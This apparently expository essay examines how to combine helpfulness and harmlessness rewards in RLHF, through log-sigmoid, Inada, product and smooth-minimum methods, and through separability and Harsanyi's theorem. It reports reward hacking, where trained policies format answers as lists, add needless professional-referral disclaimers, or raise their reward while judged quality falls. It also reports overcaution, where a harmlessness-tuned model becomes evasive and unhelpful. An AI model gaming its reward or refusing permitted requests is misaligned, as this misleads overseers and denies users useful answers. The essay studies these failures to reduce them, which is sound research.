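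Wanting a response to be both helpful and harmless therefore leads back to addition. Of the two candidates that tied under the raw sum, one beat each reference 90% of the time, and the other beat them 45% and 99% of the time. Their chances of being good on both criteria are $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ and $0.45\times0.99=0.4455$. Training on the transformed sum favours the balanced candidate by 1.8 to 1 at $\beta=1$, and by about 20 to 1 at $\beta=0.2$.

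The curve also limits how much one reward can make up for another. Raising a reward above its reference level adds at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the sum, so being extremely helpful can't make up for falling 5 points short on harmlessness. This limit mostly disappears when both rewards are low, because they are on the nearly straight part of the curve, where the transformed sum behaves like the raw sum. For example, if one response is 6 points below its reference on helpfulness and 2 below on harmlessness, and another is 4 below on each, the transformed sum favours the balanced one by only 1.1 to 1.

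### The reference acts as a weight

Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights, because they see no clear interpretation for weighting them. They adjust the references instead. Lowering the reference for one reward makes that reward flatten out sooner, so training concentrates on the other. If a response beats its helpfulness reference 90% of the time and its harmlessness reference 50% of the time, the slopes of the transformed rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so a small gain in harmlessness adds five times as much to the sum as an equal gain in helpfulness.

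The choice of reference can change which response ranks first. The table gives the probability that each of responses A, B and C is good on both criteria, for three different choices of the references, if we treat their scores as Bradley–Terry rewards.

| Reference scores | A (10, 1) | B (7, 3) | C (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 12% | 49% | **53%** |
| (5, 3) | 12% | **44%** | 20% |
| (10, 1) | **25%** | 4% | 0.2% |

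Each response wins once, so a developer who adopts the log-sigmoid has to decide how good is good enough on helpfulness and on harmlessness, instead of how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. Many people will find this decision easier, but it matters just as much.

Wang and colleagues advise choosing a reference that is good, achievable for the model, and in a range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Their default for a single reward is the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses to the prompt. To estimate it, they sample 64 responses per prompt, then train small models to predict the mean and spread of the rewards, assuming a normal distribution. For harmlessness, they use stock refusals such as "I can't answer that", since a refusal is already harmless enough.

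### Tests of the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with much smaller reward models of 220 million parameters each. They repeated the training with many KL penalty weights and compared models that had moved equally far from the starting policy. A curve that flattens rewards also makes them change the policy less, so a comparison at one fixed weight would have mixed up the effect of the curve's shape with the strength of training. To cover a similar range of KL divergences, they needed penalty weights of about 0.01 to 0.11 for the transformed sum and 0.07 to 0.19 for the best raw sum.

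The researchers first tested one reward at a time. Training on the transformed reward gave higher win rates than training on the raw reward at every distance from the starting policy. This held whether responses were judged by a larger reward model not used in training or by a PaLM 2 model prompted to compare them. Training on the transformed reward also produced fewer responses with extremely high or low rewards. The researchers also counted two shortcuts that raise the reward without improving the answer: formatting everything as a list and telling the user to talk to a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both were common after training on the raw reward and much rarer after training on the transformed one.

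To make the comparison fair when combining the two rewards, they tried nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the raw sum and reported the best. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum, and its lead was largest in models that had moved far from the starting policy. In those models, training on the raw sum had driven harmlessness scores very high, even though helpfulness had the larger weight, and the policy had then exploited flaws in the helpfulness reward even more than when it trained on helpfulness alone.

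The cleanest evidence for the combination rule comes from an experiment without training. The researchers sampled up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. The transformed sum won here too, and also in lightly trained models, where there was little reward hacking to prevent, so the gain must come mostly from favouring responses that do well on both criteria. However, a response counted as a win only if it did well on both, which is what the transformed sum is designed to favour. A developer who would accept slightly worse harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness would score the two rules differently. The judge was also trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

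One of their ablations is important for anyone designing a curve. Using the helpfulness reward, they removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since the offset cancels in the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than the raw reward. The reward's zero point differs from prompt to prompt, so a constant reference can be so low for some prompts that the transformed reward flattens out before the answers are any good.

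*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the log-sigmoid independently, but with only one reward. The experiments trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on a public dataset of general comparisons. The paper's own method drops the logarithm and uses $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, the probability of beating the reference. A DeepSeek model judged the results after one pass through the data. Win rates are measured against the starting model and corrected for length.

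| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | **70.8%** | 1,207 | **5.06** |

The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse that followed training on the raw reward, but the model ended up slightly worse than it began on one benchmark and slightly better on the other. During training, the model's reward kept rising while its win rate fell. Standardising the reward, which helps when several rewards have different scales, did not prevent the collapse.

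Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should have both an upper and a lower bound, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound. But they used a single, very weak penalty weight of 0.005, and in a separate test with the raw reward they found that a stronger penalty reduced reward hacking, so the log-sigmoid might also have done better with a stronger penalty. They also acknowledge that the sigmoid hardly improved the best model reached during training. It kept the model good for longer, so stopping at the wrong moment did less harm. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, even the raw reward caused no collapse.

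The plain sigmoid's success with one reward is a poor reason to use it when adding several. The sum of sigmoids is the expected number of criteria on which a response beats its reference. A response with win rates of 50% and 50% therefore gets the same score as one with 1% and 99%, although the first has a 25% chance of beating the reference on both criteria and the second about 1%, if the criteria are independent. The sigmoid also flattens at the bottom as well as at the top, so once a response is terrible on one criterion, making it worse barely lowers the sum.

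### The Inada reward transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues start from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how a person's satisfaction depends on how much they consume. Their illustration is bread:

1. More bread always gives more satisfaction.
2. Each extra piece gives less than the one before.
3. As the amount of bread grows without limit, the value of an extra piece falls to zero.
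4. As the amount of bread falls to zero, the value of an extra piece becomes infinite.

A standard function that meets all four is $U(c)=(c^{1-\gamma}-1)/(1-\gamma)$ for positive $\gamma$, which becomes $\ln c$ when $\gamma=1$. A larger $\gamma$ makes it level off faster. The function needs positive amounts, whereas rewards can be negative, so the researchers use it only above a threshold $\tau$ and attach a straight line below:

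$$f(r)=\begin{cases}U(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau,\\[2pt] s\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ marks a satisfactory reward, $\gamma$ sets the curvature above it, and $s$ is the penalty factor for rewards below it. (The paper writes $s$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty weight.) Just above the threshold, the function's slope is 1 for any $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, the slope falls to 0.1 when the reward is 9 points above the threshold.

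Despite its name, the resulting function does not satisfy all the Inada conditions. Below the threshold, each lost point of reward lowers the function's value by the same amount, so the second condition fails there. The fourth fails too, since the slope never exceeds $s$. This matters because an infinite slope at the bottom would stop gains in other rewards from making up for a very bad score. But an infinite penalty would make training unworkable, and Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural minimum at which to put one.

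In their main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward. Suppose the second reward of A, B and C is harmlessness, with $\tau=3$, $\gamma=1$ and $s=2$. The totals become 6 for A, 7 for B and 4.7 for C, so B wins. A response with rewards (14, 0) would still beat B, with a total of 8. If the threshold is 0 instead, all three harmlessness rewards are above it, and the totals are 10.7, 8.4 and 5.6. A then wins by 2.3 points, compared with 1 point under the raw sum. A threshold that is too low therefore makes the original problem worse, because the transformation shrinks the differences in harmlessness but not in helpfulness.

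### What the Inada experiment shows

The researchers used Gemma 2B for the policy and both reward models, and a larger Gemma model as the judge. They compared each trained model with one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. After trying 24 settings for the harmlessness reward, they chose $\tau=0$, $\gamma=1$ and $s=2$, which gave the highest average of the two win rates on a validation set.

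The reported win rates leave out ties. On harmlessness, the judge called 55% of comparisons ties, and the transformed model won 75% of the rest, so it won about 34% of all comparisons and lost 11%. The table adds an average that counts each tie as half a win. "Shift only" is one of the 18 settings tried on the helpfulness reward, with $\tau=-3$, $\gamma=0$ and $s=1$.

| Setting | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Mean | Mean with ties as half |
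|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen transformation | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.635 | 0.565 |
| No steeper slope ($s=1$) | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.475 | 0.42 |
| No curvature ($\gamma=0$) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.58 |
| Shift only | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.635 | 0.56 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the curve that gives the method its name contributes very little. Removing it lowers the mean win rate by one point, or raises it by one and a half points if ties count as half a win. Removing the steeper slope lowers the mean win rate by 16 points. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say the slope, which penalises very harmful responses, matters more. If so, two straight lines that meet at the threshold would be enough.

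But the last row of the table casts doubt even on this. With $\gamma=0$ and $s=1$, the formula reduces to $f(r)=r-\tau$, which only adds a constant to the reward and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Yet this model scored 0.75 and 0.52 against the raw sum, the same as the chosen transformation. Four more settings in the grid only shift one of the rewards, and their win rates for harmlessness and helpfulness were 0.66 and 0.51, 0.47 and 0.67, 0.67 and 0.53, and 0.47 and 0.57. All five settings beat the baseline on average, although they have the same optimal policy. A shift can disturb early training, before the algorithm has learned to subtract it, and training runs also differ by chance. Either way, differences as large as the headline result can appear without any change in how the rewards trade off.

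The paper's standard errors of about 0.01 don't settle this, because they are what one would expect from scoring a single trained model on 2,000 test prompts and don't measure how much a second training run would differ. Choosing the setting on a validation set doesn't help much either, because the same trained model is then scored on the test set, so a lucky training run would raise both scores.

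Other rows also don't fit the explanation. If a steeper slope works by penalising harmful responses, raising it further should make the model more harmless. But with the threshold and curvature held at their chosen values, raising $s$ from 1 to 2 to 3 lowered the harmlessness win rate from 0.88 to 0.75 to 0.59 and raised the helpfulness win rate from 0.07 to 0.52 to 0.63. The strangest result is at $s=1$, where the curve never rewards an extra point of harmlessness more than the raw sum does. That model should, if anything, have been less cautious than the baseline, but it became so evasive that it lost nearly every untied comparison on helpfulness.

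The baseline was also weaker than it should have been. The researchers always gave the two raw rewards equal weight, whereas Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings. If most harmlessness rewards are below zero, doubling the slope below zero is close to doubling the weight on harmlessness, which a developer could do without a non-linear function. The researchers also kept the KL penalty weight at 0.2 in every run, so some settings pushed the policy harder than others.

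Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one constant threshold for all prompts and note that this differs from Wang and colleagues, whose ablation had found a constant reference of 0 to be harmful. The two results do not directly conflict, because the ablation used a different curve and the helpfulness reward. A reward model may learn similar offsets for similar prompts, which would give a constant threshold some meaning, but nothing in its training ensures that it does.

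The sample answers favour the transformed model, which dropped the medical disclaimers and answered more readily. When asked whether Barbie had a love interest, the baseline said she did not, while the transformed model named Ken. But the transformed model's answers were not always accurate, and neither reward was specifically for accuracy. The baseline said it knew little about the actress Suzanne Somers, while the transformed model said she played Cindy in *Three's Company*, when her character was called Chrissy.

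Maura-Rivero and colleagues presented the paper again at a workshop in May 2026 with the same results. They list the model's small size and the choice of threshold as open problems. The idea that an extra point should count for more when a reward is low is still reasonable. To test it properly, someone would have to train several models per setting, compare them at equal KL divergence, and include raw sums with a range of weights.

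### Products, smooth minimums and changing weights

Newer work often uses a product instead of a sum. *C-MORAL* (2026), on designing molecules with language models, rejects the plain average because training can maximise one easy property and sacrifice another. It instead uses the geometric mean of the scores or a smooth version of the minimum.

Adding non-linear functions of the rewards can rank first an option that no weighted sum would. Suppose B scored (7, 2.4) instead of (7, 3). In a weighted sum, B would beat A only if the second reward counted more than 2.1 times as much as the first, and would beat C only if that reward counted less than 1.9 times as much. No weights satisfy both conditions, so no weighted sum ranks B first. The product does, because B's product is 16.8, while A's is 10 and C's is 16. If the best compromise scored above the straight line between the extremes, as the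 original B does, suitable weights would find it.

Both alternatives rank responses in the same order as a sum of transformed rewards. The geometric mean gives the same order as adding the logarithms of the rewards. The smooth minimum, $-\log\sum_i e^{-r_i}$, gives the same order as adding $-e^{-r_i}$, and it ranks C first in the original example. Rewards that give the same order can still produce different policies, because training also depends on the size of the gaps between the responses' scores. At $\beta=1$, adding the logarithms makes B 2.1 times as likely as A, and using the geometric mean as the reward makes it 4.1 times as likely.

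Multiplying rewards requires positive scores, and the method used to make them positive can matter more than the multiplication. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), on ranking lists of items, rescales each score so that the worst in the sampled group gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then raises anything below a small positive floor to that floor and takes a weighted geometric mean. In a group of A, B and C, A has the worst second reward and C the worst first reward, so each gets the floor score on one criterion and B wins easily. The same would happen if every response were excellent, because the scores are relative to the group. A low score therefore needn't mean that anything is wrong with the response. The paper also cautions that the geometric mean doesn't guarantee an improvement on every objective.

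Applying a non-linear function to a pass-or-fail reward does nothing that changing its weight couldn't, because the reward takes only two values and any increasing function just moves them closer together or further apart. The second complaint against the raw sum still applies in a different form, since one whole criterion can become easy while another remains hard. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which the total reward rose while the accuracy of the answers fell, because the format and length rewards were approaching their maximum.

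*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) responds by normalising each reward separately, then adjusting its weight during training according to how close the reward is to its upper limit. This applies diminishing returns to the model's average performance on a criterion, whereas the log-sigmoid applies them to each response. At any moment the method still adds rewards with fixed weights, so a response that fails badly on one criterion can make up for it on the others.

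*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) suggests that the choice of function is only part of the problem. It compares nine existing ways of combining objectives when training models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on maths problems. One is the smooth Tchebycheff method, which focuses on the objective furthest from its ideal value and is closely related to the smooth minimum. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods, including smooth Tchebycheff and the linear sum, made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, the ninth method failed again, but smooth Tchebycheff and the other six non-linear methods avoided the trade-off, and only the linear sum still had it.

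### Signs of a badly chosen function

A developer can detect a badly chosen reference early by averaging the slope of the log-sigmoid, $1-P(\text{good})$, over a batch of responses for each reward. If the average is close to 0 from the start, the reference is too low, and the transformed reward has flattened out before the model has improved. If it stays close to 1, the reference is too high, and the transformed sum is close to a raw sum. For the Inada transformation, the share of responses above the threshold gives similar information.

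Evasive answers are harder to detect from the scores, since a refusal can score very well on harmlessness. The model with $s=1$ had the highest harmlessness win rate of all 24 settings, and the judge called 82% of its harmlessness comparisons ties. A high win rate with many ties is therefore a reason to check helpfulness and read the answers. Wang and colleagues found one evasive pattern by sorting a heavily trained model's answers into topics. The most common topic was advice to talk to a professional, and they could then count how often it appeared in other models' answers.

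If the reward keeps rising while an independent judge prefers the model's answers less and less, the function is not limiting reward hacking. Fu and colleagues saw this with the log-sigmoid. With their bounded sigmoid, the training reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so they could use the plateau to decide when to stop training.

Lu and Jiang offer a check that works for any function. For a small training step of size $\eta$ under a KL penalty, they show that the average of reward $m$ changes by approximately

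$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y}(r_m,\,u)\big],$$

where $u$ is the combined score. A reward rises if responses with a high combined score tend to score well on that reward, and falls if they tend to score badly. If A, B and C are equally likely, the raw sum has a covariance of 3 with the first reward and −1.4 with the second, so the first step of training lowers the second reward. After taking logarithms, the covariances are −0.5 and 0.3, so the first reward falls instead. A developer can calculate these numbers from a batch of scored responses before training begins, and should recalculate them as training goes on, because the signs can change as the policy moves.

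## When adding the transformed rewards is justified

The log-sigmoid and Inada methods both add the transformed rewards, and the geometric mean and the smooth minimum rank responses in the same order as a sum of transformed rewards would. But a sensible transformation for each reward doesn't by itself justify adding the results. One argument for adding starts from how people trade one quality against another, a second from how they choose under risk, and a third from the chance that a response meets every criterion. These arguments need different premises and support adding different quantities.

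### Separable rankings

Suppose three reward models score helpfulness, harmlessness and clarity. A developer compares two responses that both score 5 for clarity, and prefers the one with helpfulness 7 and harmlessness 3 to the one with helpfulness 10 and harmlessness 1. If the developer's ranking is separable, the trade-off between some rewards does not depend on the levels of the others, so the developer would have the same preference if both responses scored 2 for clarity, or both scored 9.

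Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example where separability fails. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline, but prefers the bicycle if she has none. Her ranking of vehicles therefore depends on how much gasoline she has.

Any sum of transformed rewards is separable, because a reward on which two responses agree adds the same amount to both totals and cancels. The surprising part is that the converse also holds. Suppose a ranking is continuous, at least three rewards matter to it, and every group of rewards is separable from the rest. Then there are functions $f_i$ for which the ranking is the same as ranking by

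$$\sum_i f_i(r_i).$$

Bergstrom credits Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959) with the first satisfactorily general proof. Gorman took up the same problem in *Conditions for Additive Separability* (1968), and people in machine learning refer to the Debreu–Gorman theorem.

If a higher score is always better, each $f_i$ is increasing. The functions need not be linear, concave, or the same for every reward. The utilitarian rule uses linear functions and the Nash product uses logarithms, and both are sums in this sense. So a developer who accepts separability has accepted adding the transformed rewards, and only the shape of the functions is still open to debate.

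### Why a third reward helps

The heart of the proof is a way of measuring rewards in equal steps. Write a response's helpfulness, harmlessness and clarity as a triple, starting from $(0,0,0)$, and let $\sim$ mean "equally good". Pick a small improvement in helpfulness, from 0 to $a_1$. Then find the improvements $b_1$ in harmlessness and $c_1$ in clarity that are worth exactly as much. Each of these is one step. Next find levels $a_2$ and $b_2$ that are worth two steps:

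$$(a_2,0,0)\sim(a_1,b_1,0)\sim(0,b_2,0).$$

If steps add up like numbers, $(a_2,b_1,0)$ and $(a_1,b_2,0)$ must be equally good, since each contains three. Separability guarantees it:

1. A step of harmlessness is worth a step of clarity when helpfulness is 0, so it is also worth one when helpfulness is $a_1$. Therefore $(a_1,b_1,0)\sim(a_1,0,c_1)$, and so $(a_2,0,0)\sim(a_1,0,c_1)$.
2. Both of these last triples have a harmlessness of 0. Raising it to $b_1$ in both gives $(a_2,b_1,0)\sim(a_1,b_1,c_1)$.
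3. The same reasoning with helpfulness and harmlessness exchanged gives $(a_1,b_2,0)\sim(a_1,b_1,c_1)$.

Both responses are as good as a third, so they are equally good. We used clarity to compare the other two qualities. Repeating this with smaller and smaller steps gives each function's values at closely spaced points, and continuity determines the values between them. Debreu stated the argument geometrically, using three families of parallel lines in a plane.

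With only two rewards there is no yardstick, and separability is not enough. This matters because helpfulness and harmlessness are the usual pair. Bergstrom's counterexample ranks pairs by $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2^2$, which rises with both scores. The pairs (1, 1) and (3, 0) both get 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both get 17. If a sum $f(x_1)+g(x_2)$ gave the same ranking, we would have

$$f(1)+g(1)=f(3)+g(0),\qquad f(3)+g(2)=f(8)+g(1).$$

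Adding these equations and cancelling gives $f(1)+g(2)=f(8)+g(0)$, so (1, 2) and (8, 0) would have to tie, but their scores are 7 and 8. The requirement that such cancellations always work is called double cancellation, and Bergstrom reports that for two rewards it is the exact condition for using a sum. A formula with a product term can still give the same ranking as a sum. For example, $1+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ equals $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)$, and its logarithm is $\log(1+x_1)+\log(1+x_2)$.

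### Finding the function

Bergstrom shows that multiplying all the functions in a sum by the same positive number and adding a constant to each preserve the ranking, but any other change to them alters it. A developer who knows the trade-offs can therefore use the steps in the proof to measure the curve instead of taking one from a textbook. If one, two and three equal steps of harmlessness raise a response's score from 0 to 1, 3 and 7, then $f$ is 1, 2 and 3 at those scores, which fits $f(r)=\log_2(1+r)$.

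Also requiring that rankings stay the same when every utility is multiplied by the same positive factor leaves only logarithms and powers $r^p$, with a minus sign in front if $p$ is negative. Cousins (2021) shows this for rules that treat all groups alike, in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*. If moving utilities closer to their average must never make things worse, $p$ can't exceed 1. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) uses the same theorem to build measures of fairness for automated decisions.

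For responses A, B and C, which score (10, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4), the exponent settles everything. A wins if $p$ is above about 0.73, C wins if it is below about −1.6, and B wins in between, including at $p=0$, which stands for the logarithm. But the condition on scale only makes sense if zero means something, and for a reward learned from comparisons a developer has to supply the zero. (As printed, Cousins's theorem derives the additive form without assuming separability. It needs the assumption, since adding the average utility to the lowest one gives a rule that meets the other conditions and is not a sum.)

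Ten criteria form 1,022 groups that leave at least one criterion out, but by another result of Gorman's, checking nine overlapping pairs for separability is enough. If two overlapping groups are separable, so are the groups formed by combining them or removing their overlap. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which this shortcut fails because the separability is not strict, meaning that a preference can become a tie when other scores change. Maximin has the same property, since it ranks (5, 6) above (4, 9) if a third score is 10 but ranks them equally if the third score is 1. Changing the third score never reverses the order, but no sum reproduces maximin's rankings.

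### Rankings that no sum can represent

Suppose two reward models detect insults and a third scores helpfulness. An insult lowers a response's overall value as much as losing 4 points of helpfulness would, whether one detector finds it or both do. The table gives the overall value of two responses, depending on whether the second detector finds an insult.

| Response | Second detector finds nothing | Second detector finds an insult |
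|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5, first detector finds nothing | **5** | 1 |
| Helpfulness 7, first detector finds an insult | 3 | **3** |

The order reverses, which cannot happen in a sum because the second detector would add the same amount to both responses. Halving the weights gives the right penalty when both detectors flag the insult, but only half the right penalty when one does. The solution is to merge the detectors first, for instance by taking the more severe score, and then add the merged score to helpfulness. A theorem in Bergstrom's notes justifies this by showing that a group that is separable from the rest can be replaced by a single score, even if its members aren't separable from each other.

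Separability also fails if one criterion matters only when another is met. A short wrong answer to a maths problem is no better than a long wrong answer, but a sum that rewards brevity in correct answers rewards it equally in wrong ones. More of the same quality can even improve one answer and make another worse, as accurate detail does in answers about baking bread and about nerve gas. No choice of transformations fixes this, because each transformation depends on only one reward.

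With personal rewards, separability means that a choice between Ann's interests and Ben's can't depend on how a third person, Cleo, is doing. Cousins calls this independence of unconcerned agents. Someone who values equality may disagree with it. If Cleo has 5, they may prefer giving Ann and Ben 5 each to giving them 8 and 3, because then all three are equal. If Cleo has 20, neither option makes all three equal, so they may prefer 8 and 3 for its larger total. Rules that weight people by their rank from worst-off to best-off violate separability for this sort of reason.

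The theorem also doesn't apply to every set of rewards. Bergstrom's definition assumes that any scores in one group can occur with any scores in the others. A request for a nerve gas recipe probably has no response that is both very helpful and very harmless, so part of the ranking covers combinations that nobody will see or judge. The usual statement of the theorem also requires scores that vary without gaps. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) quotes a version by Peter Wakker that requires each component's possible levels to be connected, a condition that pass-or-fail rewards don't meet.

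A developer can look for cases where adding the rewards isn't justified by showing judges two responses that differ on two criteria, asking which is better overall, and asking again after changing a third criterion equally in both. If judges reverse their choice more often than they would by chance, the developer should merge the criteria involved or make them conditional before adding them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

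Separability doesn't determine the shape of the curve, but a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 does, and it supports a straight line. The theorem starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in the 1940s.

In this theory, utilities come from choices between lotteries. We set the utility of Ann's best outcome to 1 and her worst to 0. If she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then B has a utility of 0.7 for her. If her choices meet a few consistency conditions, she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These numbers are usually called von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities.

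Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences obey expected utility theory, that society's do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. These assumptions imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual VNM utilities, plus a constant. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this with little more than two coin tosses. Let $W(a,b)$ be society's utility when Ann's utility is $a$ and Ben's is $b$, with $W(0,0)=0$.

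| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | $(a,b)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Apart | $(a,0)$ | $(0,b)$ |

Ann has an even chance of $a$ or 0 in both lotteries, and Ben has an even chance of $b$ or 0 in both. Neither has any reason to prefer one lottery, so society must be indifferent too. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives

$$W(a,b)=W(a,0)+W(0,b).$$

By the definition of her utility, Ann is indifferent between a certain outcome with utility $a$ and a lottery that gives her best outcome with probability $a$ and her worst outcome otherwise. If Ben's utility stays at 0, society must be indifferent too, so $W(a,0)=a\,W(1,0)$. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so $W(a,b)=w_A\,a+w_B\,b$, where $w_A=W(1,0)$ and $w_B=W(0,1)$.

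If society only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, a person's weight can be negative or zero. If society must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights are positive. The theorem doesn't determine their size. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) stresses that no theorem of this kind can guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has meaning, which brings back the problem of comparing units.

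### Why the theorem tells against a further curve

Suppose a rule adds the logarithms of VNM utilities and maximises the expected total. Three responses give Ann and Ben utilities of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4). The sums of logarithms are 2.2, 2.2 and 2.8, so the rule selects (4, 4) over a coin toss between the other two. But the coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5 instead of 4, so both prefer it.

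*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses this point to reconcile the two theorems. The Debreu–Gorman theorem allows a non-linear function of each utility. Under Harsanyi's theorem, that function must be a straight line if the individual and social utilities are all VNM utilities. The log-sigmoid and the Inada transformation are therefore hard to defend for adding up people's VNM utilities, unless one gives up one of Harsanyi's premises.

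*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small departures from the unanimity condition lead to rules that are close to a weighted sum, so a developer can't justify a very different rule by pointing to a few minor exceptions.

The theorem is less restrictive than it seems when there are few options. In its proof of the theorem, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) observes that if individual preferences are diverse enough, a linear combination of them can express any expected-utility ranking of a menu. Responses A, B and C, with Ann and Ben, are such a case. The logarithms of their Nash products differ by exactly as much as weighted sums with weights of 0.43 for Ann and 1.01 for Ben, so nobody could tell the two rules apart on those three responses. The difference appears with a fourth response or another prompt, because Harsanyi's weights must be the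 same for every response and prompt. A language model can give an enormous number of responses and has only a handful of rewards, so in practice the restriction is severe.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists some of the objections critics have raised to the premises. Someone who thinks equality is valuable in itself may care whether Ann and Ben do well in the same outcome or in different ones, and so reject the indifference between the two coin tosses. Peter Diamond objected that society may prefer a fair lottery between two people to choosing one of them, which conflicts with expected utility theory at the level of society. People can also agree because of opposite mistakes. If Ann is sure a horse will win and Ben is sure it will lose, they want to bet against each other, but it isn't obvious that society should value the bet as highly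 as they do. Pitis notes that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, and suggests using those of the agent that does the combining.

The proof breaks down sooner for criteria than for people. Let the two columns be helpfulness and harmlessness. The lottery "together" gives a response that is good on both half the time and bad on both otherwise. The lottery "apart" always gives a response with one serious fault. A developer who wants responses that are good in every respect has a strong reason to prefer "together", since "apart" never produces one. The developer overrules no one by choosing it, because helpfulness and harmlessness have no interests of their own. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding people's utilities, but it supports adding scores on criteria only if the person judging is indifferent between the two lotteries.

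### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. As Greaves reports their argument, Harsanyi showed at most that overall good is a sum of VNM utilities. Utilitarians want to add well-being, and the theorem doesn't connect VNM utilities to well-being.

The difference can be large. Suppose well-being has a natural scale, and Ann is cautious about risking it. She is indifferent between a certain 4 and a coin toss between 1 and 9. Her VNM utility could then be the square root of her well-being, since the square roots of 1 and 9 average 2, which is the square root of 4. If everyone is like Ann, Harsanyi's sum adds square roots of well-being, which is a concave rule that gives priority to the worse-off. The theorem forbids applying a further curve to VNM utility, but VNM utility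 may already be a curved function of well-being.

Greaves replies that well-being had no such natural scale that VNM utility could fail to match. Before decision theory, people could say that one life went better than another, but what they meant by this didn't determine whether one gain was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi used choices under risk to fix the scale, then asked whether good adds up on it. On Greaves's account, the objection is a dispute about the word "well-being", not about ethics.

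Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the theorem in another way. They start with a ranking of riskless outcomes and consider whether one can extend it to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. If a utilitarian ranks outcomes by total well-being and such an extension exists, then a sum of VNM utilities gives the same ranking. Given enough variety among outcomes, two sums that give the same ranking can differ only in scale and constants, so each person's VNM utility must be a straight-line function of that person's well-being. This is a good reply for someone who already adds well-being, but someone who adds square roots of well-being can use the same argument to conclude that VNM utility measures the square root.

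Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, restates the objection as a claim about measurement. VNM theory only requires numbers that put lotteries in the right order, and many other numbers do that equally well, while a utilitarian needs numbers whose differences are meaningful. He grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not think it is enough to give utilitarians the numbers they need.

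For a developer, the dispute is about what the personal rewards are meant to represent. If they are VNM utilities, Harsanyi's premises imply that they should be added untransformed. If they measure well-being on some other scale, the premises allow a nonlinear transformation before adding, and people's attitudes to risk determine its shape.

### What learned rewards leave out

Rewards learned from comparisons probably don't represent people's preferences over lotteries, because people only chose between two fixed responses. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) appeals to Harsanyi's theorem to justify averaging users' utilities, but the utilities in its model are Bradley–Terry rewards. The difference between two such rewards reflects how consistently a user chooses one response over the other. Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities that represent preferences over lotteries,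 so it doesn't justify adding these rewards.

Ann's rewards for A, B and C are 10, 7 and 4, so B lies exactly halfway between the others. If these were VNM utilities, she would be indifferent between an assistant that always gives B and one that gives A half the time and C the other half, but she might well not be. If she would accept the unpredictable assistant only when it gives A at least 80% of the time, B's utility on the same scale is $4+0.8\times 6=8.8$. If Ben's scores stay the same, B's total rises from 10 to 11.8 and overtakes A's 11.

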